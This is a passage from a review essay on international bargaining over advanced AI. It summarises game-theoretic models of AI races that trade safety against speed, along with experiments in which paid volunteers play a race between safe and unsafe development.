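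The most direct reason to refuse is the risk of seizure. The state that hosts the hardware could expel its partner's engineers and change the system's aims. If the system is powerful enough, the partner may never get a chance to retaliate. The states could spread the hardware over both territories, so that neither could run the system without the other. This protects each state against seizure, but it also lets either one stop the system whenever it dislikes the results.

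A state could also honour the agreement in public while building a second system in secret. The joint project would make this easier, because the state's engineers would learn what works. Even a state that did not want to cheat might build a secret system in case its partner did the same. The states would also have to agree on who gives up its separate programme first. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on this question when they debated the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

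Finally, a state may withdraw if it loses influence under the arrangement. In the example, one wrong forecast about cyberattacks cut South's weight from 50% to about 27%. If South values that weight roughly as it would a 27% chance in the lottery, it would want to leave after the first year, because it needs 37% to prefer sharing to an even race. North can foresee this, so the promise of extra weight for good forecasts is worth less to North from the start.

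A state that expects to gain strength can reassure its partner by giving some of that strength away. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. An equal division of computing power, as in Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory, could provide the same reassurance, but only if each state could tell how much computing power the other had.

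### Inspections that reveal too much

States could solve many commitment problems if they caught cheating early enough to respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this. Arms races waste resources for the same reason wars do, and a government can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect. Fear of secret cheating therefore doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because it leaves open why states don't agree to more inspection.

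One explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal needs enough inspection to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it leaves the inspected side exposed, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model of two states, in which state A offers a settlement and state B may secretly arm. Without inspections, a deal can hold if

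δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, G is what B gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1. The left side is what B stands to lose through discovery, whether A detects the effort or B's new weapons reveal it. The right side is B's expected profit from cheating.

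Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive to B. But they may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. If this shift is large enough, A gains more by breaking the deal and using what its inspectors have learned than by keeping it.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered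 weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

In a shared AI project, the two sides would not have to inspect each other's work on the common system, because their engineers would be working on it together. The difficulty would be detecting secret projects elsewhere. A rival can probably find very large data centres from outside, as it could warships, but finding out what runs inside them is harder, since the same machines may be serving an intelligence agency. Inspection also carries a risk that it did not carry with warships, because an inspector who can read all the numbers that make up an AI model can copy the model.

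Civilian uses of AI also make a deal harder to reach. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian applications, so states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. A ban on all large data centres would be easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would cost both economies far more.

Verification could still work despite these problems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses past agreements to argue that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. An agreement can survive cheating that is too small to decide the outcome. For AI, this depends on whether a small secret project could be decisive, especially one that starts from the joint project's results.

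### Haggling over a deal that is meant to last

Better enforcement can make negotiation harder. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) describes cooperation as having two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each must be kept from breaking it. Concern for the future helps with enforcement, because a state that cheats loses many years of benefits. But it also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for just as long.

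Fearon models the bargaining as a contest of endurance between two states that prefer different deals. Let x and y be the yearly value to the first state of the deal it prefers and of its rival's favourite, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs of having no deal, and r the rate at which both discount the future. If neither side gives way at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

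With x = 1, y = 0, both costs equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the states take one year on average to agree. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5%, they take two years.

Two governments have strong reason to fight over the starting weights of a system that will make decisions for decades. More encouragingly, the formula implies a shorter delay when having no deal is more costly. If both costs were 10 instead of 5, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate would be six months. Governments should therefore settle sooner if they see each month without a deal as another month of dangerous racing, though those that think they are winning may not see it that way.

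The result assumes that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that if states can propose any compromise, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction about delay. His model also implies that, between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce than balanced ones, since the side with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. An even lottery may be fair when the states sign, but it produces the most lopsided outcome possible.

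Past negotiations don't clearly show whether haggling or distrust is the greater obstacle. Many studies that Fearon reviews find that talks stalled over who should concede, with little sign that anyone feared cheating. But he warns that states rarely begin serious talks unless they already think they could enforce the result, so where distrust prevented a deal, historians have few negotiations to study. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to an arms control agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and that at present they do not seem to be.

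The theory is better at listing obstacles to a deal than at predicting when they will prevent one. Fearon concedes that states always have secrets and never have a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

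### Incompatible values, domestic politics and permanent loss

Two states can have completely opposed aims and still both prefer a deal. This happens in the lottery example at e = 1, because both states want to avoid a disaster. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. He would have to establish more than this conflict of objectives to rule out a deal.

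Values alone would prevent a deal between two evenly matched states only if their enmity, e, went far beyond the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use. If e is greater than 2, each state would prefer certain disaster to an even chance of winning or losing. Each would then prefer the race to the lottery because the race is more dangerous. Some fanatics may hold such values, but a government that wants to survive presumably doesn't.

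Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler, not because it was unsure what would. This looks like a clash of values, but it is also consistent with a commitment problem, since each concession would have made Germany stronger and better able to demand the next one. It is hard to tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right, and the same would be true of a failed negotiation over AI.

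A state could also reject the lottery on principle. Powell cites work by Hassner on holy places, which disputing parties often regard as indivisible. A government might likewise refuse to stake its constitution or religion on a draw, even though racing puts them at greater risk. A higher expected value would not resolve this objection, because the government objects to gambling with these things at all. It might still agree to a shared system that left its constitution and religion alone.

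Domestic politics is a more serious problem for the theory, which treats each state as a single person. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others bear the losses, though he considers them very important in practice. In the lottery example with e = 1 and even odds, the deal is worth 0.125 more than racing. A leader who expected to gain more than that personally from running a national programme would refuse the deal, even though it was better for the country. Powell adds that a struggle between factions inside one country can lead to war if the factions cannot make binding promises to each other, even where the two states would have stayed at peace had each acted as a single person.

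Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition to arms control often comes from the verification problem. Hawks on one side reject any deal without intrusive inspections, which the other side cannot safely allow. Better ways to verify would weaken that kind of opposition, but would not sway companies or officials who oppose a deal because they profit from a race.

The last worry is that the state that loses the lottery could lose permanently. A state can rebuild and try again after losing an ordinary negotiation, but it may never get that chance if its rival directs a very powerful AI system. This fear is reasonable, but it counts against racing as well. With e = 1 and even odds, each state has a 65% chance of ending up with nothing in a race, through disaster or defeat, compared with 52.5% in the lottery.

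Racing may be worth slightly more than the even lottery if the states expect no outright winner. If a race without disaster would leave two systems side by side, and each state would score that outcome at 0.7, racing would be worth 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.475 for the lottery. But the states could also build a shared system that gave each the same degree of control it would have had after the race. This would be worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 to both. Neither would have to stake everything on a single draw, though each would depend on the other's good faith for as long as the system ran.

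## Models of how racing lowers safety

Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety each state would give up to win if the bargaining fails and each builds its own system. Many start from the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the source of the enmity scale used in the earlier examples. Later models change one or two of its assumptions, and some reach opposite conclusions.

### One choice of safety level

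In the 2013 model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As before, a team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 after a disaster.

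The number µ determines how much precautions set a team back in the race. If µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains the full distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ = 10, it gains a tenth of that distance. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all the danger in this model comes from competition.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

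Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e more than losing to a rival whose system works, and the system works with probability s, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

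s = µ/(en)

and if µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones, but the strongest team still wins. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is

1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

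When every team knows every capability, all that matters is the lead, Δ, of the best team over the second-best. Say the leader's safety level is s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

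s = Δ/e

or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. The risk, averaged over all possible leads, is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e. Otherwise it is

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ]

With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
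| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any, and having fewer teams reduces it in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Even a partial merger helps. If two of three ignorant teams with e = 1 merge, the risk falls from 67% to 50%.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

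When e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so the strongest possible team chooses 0.5 and any other team chooses less.

A weak team cuts more precautions because it will probably lose, and the danger of its own system only matters if it wins. A strong team will probably win, which gives it a reason to be more careful, but the weak teams' cuts cancel that reason. Those cuts have squeezed everyone's scores into half the range they covered before, so the same small cut in safety now lets the strong team overtake twice as many possible rivals.

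If both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. The average lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. With e = 0.5, a lead of at least 0.5 gives complete safety, and this happens in a quarter of two-team races. This is why full information is safer than partial information in the middle row of the table.

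That ranking can reverse when capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 8% if they know their own capability and 23% if they know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability for this to happen. Extra teams can also make a race slightly safer if each knows only its own capability and µ is large, because they are less likely to all be weak.

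In the model, a large lead lets the leader be cautious because the rival would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake. This gives some support to the hope that a leading state could give up part of its lead for safety. But the leader in the model has no other use for its lead, since it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, and a government might want a wider margin for its own sake.

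The 2013 model also assumes that the slightest advantage wins the race for certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states introducing a dangerous military technology and vary how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. They call a race more decisive if it raises that chance more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that when capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, they conclude that public information is usually less risky than private information, a result that favours openness more than the 2013 model does.

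Two states would find it hard to decide whether to show each other their laboratories, because the effect depends on the gap between them, which they may not know until they have looked.

### A state that is behind may move first

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a new technology at once or wait until they have learned how to make it less risky. In the 2013 model, nobody learns anything by waiting. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile and the trailing state is more capable, it may use the technology while still behind.

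For example, suppose the leader will soon have a system that is 90% safe, and the laggard could deploy one today that is 20% safe. The laggard gets 0.2 if it deploys and 0.9 × (1 − e) if it waits, where e is enmity on the same scale as before. With e = 0.3, waiting gets it 0.63, so it waits. With e = 0.9, waiting gets it only 0.09, so it deploys, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 80%.

With the same numbers, sharing safety knowledge could do harm. A laggard with e = 0.9 whose system was only 5% safe would wait, because 0.05 is less than 0.09. If the leader then shared enough knowledge to make that system 20% safe, the laggard would deploy it. Sharing enough to make it 95% safe would not cause this harm. A leader should therefore be wary of sharing only a little safety knowledge with a hostile rival.

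*The IAEA Solution*, a related paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nobody has to enforce this pact, because keeping it is in both sides' interest. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. This is plausibly because a close rival has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share its discoveries.

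### Many choices between safe and unsafe work

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed v, but risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that always works unsafely, and proportionally lower for one that does so only part of the time. Each round brings a small income, and finishing first brings a large prize.

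Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculate their best strategy. Some always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Researchers later had people play a version of the game.

If the race is short, the prize dwarfs the income from each round. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Safe work is better for the pair if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

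p > 1 − 1/v

However, a safe developer gets none of the prize when it meets an unsafe one. For safe work to spread, it must do better on average against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, and this requires

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk lies between them, both developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over. Developers who copy their rival do not change this result, because in a short race they retaliate only after the other side has pulled ahead.

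In a very long race, the prize is so remote that income from each round matters more. Safe work then spreads more easily, and whether developers work unsafely depends less on speed and more on the chance of being caught. With more than two developers, their choices go against their common interest under a wider range of conditions, in both short and long races. In a short race, they work unsafely when safe work would be better for them all, because a single unsafe developer can beat the others. In a long race, they may work safely even when taking more risks would earn them more.

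Han and colleagues conclude that regulators could do harm in a short race if the risk is below the lower threshold, since unsafe work then benefits both developers. With v = 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster would fall below that threshold. They measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and in the basic model a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. They report that the thresholds for a short race stay the same if the racers share the damage, but the measure still excludes people outside the race. That may be reasonable for a failed product launch, but it omits almost everyone affected by the kind of disaster in the race argument.

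### Whether a worse disaster makes states more careful

Three papers from 2026 disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The other two argue that a severe enough danger can lead self-interested rivals to hold back.

Tan considers two states that are both ready to deploy a system worth V to its owner. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability s, and if it is not, both states suffer a loss of D. If the state that waits receives a share k of the benefits, the payoffs are

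deploying first: (1 − k)sV − (1 − s)D − I

waiting: ksV − (1 − s)D

The term (1 − s)D appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2k)s]

which does not contain D. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the first line is above zero, which requires

V > [I + (1 − s)D]/[(1 − k)s]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose s = 0.7, I = 1, D = 100 and the winner takes everything, so k = 0. Each state wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds 1.4, although deployment is worth its risk only above 44. With a prize of 10, deploying first is worth −24 and waiting while the other state deploys is worth −30. Both states would get zero if neither deployed. Raising D to 1,000 would raise the upper limit to 430 and leave the lower one at 1.4, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

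Tan's conclusion depends on what "waiting" means. He assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back gives up the prize without reducing the risk. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason for restraint. He also distinguishes his model from one published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which two states decide beforehand whether to race, and the prospect of enough harm from misalignment can keep both out.

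The cancellation fails if the two systems are not equally safe. Suppose the state in the example thinks its rival's system is 80% safe and its own only 70%. Waiting is now worth −20 and deploying −24, so it waits. If it thinks its own system is safer, the value of deploying first rises by D times the difference in safety. With D = 100 and a difference of five percentage points, this "saviour premium" is 5, enough to make a state deploy a system that is otherwise worth nothing to it. If two states each believed they were the more careful one, both would hurry, and they would hurry more the worse they thought a disaster would be. Their disagreement about who is more careful would cause this race, which could occur even if they had identical values.

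For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller accident would act as a warning unless it led governments to change the payoffs. One way to change them is to make the state that deploys post a bond, which it loses if it skips an independent safety certification. To align that state's decision with both states' interests, the bond would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, which he concedes nobody could pay. The other way is to share the prize. In the example, a state that waits would need about 49% of the benefits. A share of 40% would only raise the lower limit from 1.4 to about 7. If he is right, states that want to stop a race by sharing the benefits have to split them almost equally.

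*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reaches the opposite conclusion because it makes a different assumption about what a state achieves by holding back. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but it still can.

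Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and the uncertainty about the technology, σ, is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to pause also pauses. If it expects the rival to race, it pauses only when C exceeds about 8.9. When C is between these two levels, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

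| Equally capable states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe here because a state that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe. In the case above, pausing while the rival races reduces the risk from 15% to about 12%. That small reduction is worth having if the catastrophe is bad enough.

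A lead has mixed effects in this model. If one state is 0.2 ahead, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, the leader pauses but the laggard still races. The leader's pause lets the laggard win about 38% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues stress that their model lets the loss from a catastrophe exceed the gain from a win, and they present this as a departure from the 2013 model. The difference is smaller than it looks. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a win is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, enmity equals W/(1 + C), so raising C is equivalent to lowering enmity. In the first row of the table, the states can sustain a mutual pause if enmity is below about 0.39, and will pause regardless if it is below about 0.10.

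By the same conversion, enmity is only about 0.09 in Tan's example with a prize of 10 and a loss of 100. At that level, two ignorant teams in the 2013 model with µ = 1 would choose complete safety, but Tan's states still deploy. All three models can describe states that fear disaster far more than defeat, but restraint is useless only in Tan's.

His assumption fits the last days of a race, when a rival has a finished system and nothing can stop it. The moratorium paper is closer to an earlier stage, but it makes pausing very attractive by assuming that a pause removes all risk and that somebody still ends up with a working superintelligence.

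### Pausing when a rival can respond

Neither of these models allows a state to slow down in response to its rival slowing down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this response. Fudenberg and Koh have in mind two companies that maximise profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk as long as neither company's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached. While either company is above that level, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

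In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is a constant rate λ. If all companies race instead of keeping to the threshold, each company's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, the extra growth is worth the danger and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing by all companies cannot last. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

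Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and g is one half. The two cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. If the risk is 6% a year and companies discount the future at 15% a year, pacing is worth ten years of current profit to each company, and racing is worth about nine. Both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Companies that have already passed the threshold still face risk from their existing systems during a pause. If safety research is far behind, pausing would mean giving up years of growth while remaining in danger. With the numbers above, two tied companies pause if safety research can catch up within about 11 months, and otherwise race. At a risk of 8% a year, they would wait up to about 27 months. A race that has gone too far can therefore become harder to stop, even though everyone in it can see the dangers.

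A company in the lead may also pause and let its rival catch up, after which both keep to the threshold. It does this only when safety research is close enough; otherwise, it keeps racing and stays ahead.

Transparency helps in this model. If each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, one that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. With a risk of 6% a year, the companies keep to the slower pace only if the delay is shorter than about two years. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result because the two models involve different kinds of information. Their teams learn how strong a rival is and make only one decision, whereas a company in this model learns whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace and can retaliate if it is not. A state may therefore gain from letting inspectors check its rate of progress and lose from letting them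 reveal how close the race is, though in practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate.

Fiercer rivalry can make pacing possible at lower levels of risk. If β rises from 10% to 15%, so that each company's progress does more harm to the other, the lower cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5% a year and the upper cutoff stays the same. This happens because two companies that mostly cancel out each other's gains lose little by slowing down together. In the 2013 model, by contrast, more enmity never makes a race safer. Whether hostility between states makes racing more likely therefore depends partly on whether they can observe and respond to each other's moves.

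The model assumes that both sides know exactly where the safety threshold lies and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. If researchers need the most advanced systems to study their dangers, a pause would slow safety research as well. If the two sides disagree about the threshold, one may consider an action safe that the other considers reckless.

### The size of the effect

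These models can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The moratorium paper disproves the claim that self-interest must lead a state to race by describing a possible case in which it doesn't. The suicide region is a counterexample to the claim that a terrible enough danger must make states hold back.

These models cannot be used to measure how much a real race would lower safety, because their percentages depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as µ. For two ignorant teams with e = 1, the risk of disaster is 75% if µ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1 and zero if it is 2. The 15% risk from racing in the moratorium paper is an input to its model, taken from surveys of AI researchers. Han and colleagues used modelling because there was too little data on the AI race to study it directly.

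That more haste means less safety is also a premise of these models. They work out how far rivals would go in trading one for the other. Tan, for instance, assumes that after T years of safety research a system is safe with probability

1 − exp(−hT)

where h is the speed at which researchers learn. Suppose a race cuts the time for this research from twelve years to five. If h is 0.1 a year, the chance that the system is safe falls from 70% to 39%. If h is 1, it falls by less than one percentage point.

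## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Governments are made up of people, who may not behave in a race as game theorists calculate a perfectly rational state would. Researchers have studied how people behave by paying volunteers to compete in simple races and by asking officials and experts to act out a contest over AI. The paid games produce exact numbers, but the stakes are very small. Participants have more realistic roles in the acted contests, which cannot be repeated under identical conditions.

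### A paid race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a version of the many-round race that Han and colleagues had earlier simulated. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

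Unsafe development also earned players more straight away. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each per round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.

The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

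Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about equally often in both groups. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Their main regressions cover the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made after the first round. The table shows those players' choices next to the average earnings, in units, of players who never change course.

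| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always play Safe | Each player, if both always play Unsafe | Always Unsafe against an always Safe opponent | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who always chose Safe would have earned far more than two who always chose Unsafe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. At 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would have earned slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was hardly a mistake.

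A player could also win by taking very little risk. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards beats an opponent who always plays Safe by half a step. Over nine rounds, this strategy has a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance is 90%, and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues creates the same temptation, because the slightest advantage wins the race.

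Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60% risk as at 90%, which is a problem for theories that expect rivals to hold back once the danger is great enough. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria of their game for four simple strategies. At 60%, both players choose Unsafe throughout. At 90%, both start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe. Unsafe play should therefore have been much rarer in the 90% group. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe fails to deter states because each expects to suffer the catastrophe even if it holds back. That explanation does not apply to this game, because each player could avoid the danger by playing Safe.

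The experimenters added the 10% group later, after seeing that their original model had predicted behaviour poorly. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, and the difference was only just statistically significant. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's averages contradict it.) However, 69% of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the groups played in different months. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

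### Copying the opponent and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. In the fullest regression, an opponent's previous Unsafe choice has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means it multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

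The effect is weaker in the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient there is 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise the same player's rate from 50% to 57%. Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect a difference between reckless and careful pairs, although two players could have become reckless by copying each other in the opening rounds.

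The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less secure. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. But this figure applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients for the other cases gives a different picture:

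| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

After a player's own Unsafe choice, the sign reverses, and players who are ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. The result for two Safe choices is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. A simpler regression, which assumes the same effect in every case, gives a small positive coefficient of 0.106.

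These signs may conflict because a player can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so habitually reckless players tend to be in front. That could hide a real tendency of trailing players to gamble. To separate the effect of being behind from habitual recklessness, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random.

The regressions also explain little of the players' behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han's best model scores 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent. Players who chose Unsafe first were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this effect is also not statistically significant in the fullest model.

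### When trailing players gamble and when they give up

Earlier experiments give more support to the idea that losing makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han review work on contests and report that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize. They add that the effect varies with the rules, the players' standing and whether they have won or lost before. Taking more risk when behind can be sensible. For example, a football team trailing by one goal in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

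However, a trailing player may respond differently if catching up requires effort rather than risk. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people in a race to reach a technological target and gave some of them a head start. Players invested most when tied, somewhat less when ahead and least when behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win.

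Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) found a similar split in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. In their experiments, firms paid for research that could move them up one technological step. The experimenters made competition fiercer by cutting what two firms earned when they were level. Level firms then invested more, presumably to escape their rival. Trailing firms, which now had less to gain from drawing level, invested less, especially when little time remained.

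*Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) separates two mechanisms. The winner of an early stage has more to gain from further effort, while a competitor who is losing may gamble because there is "nothing to lose".

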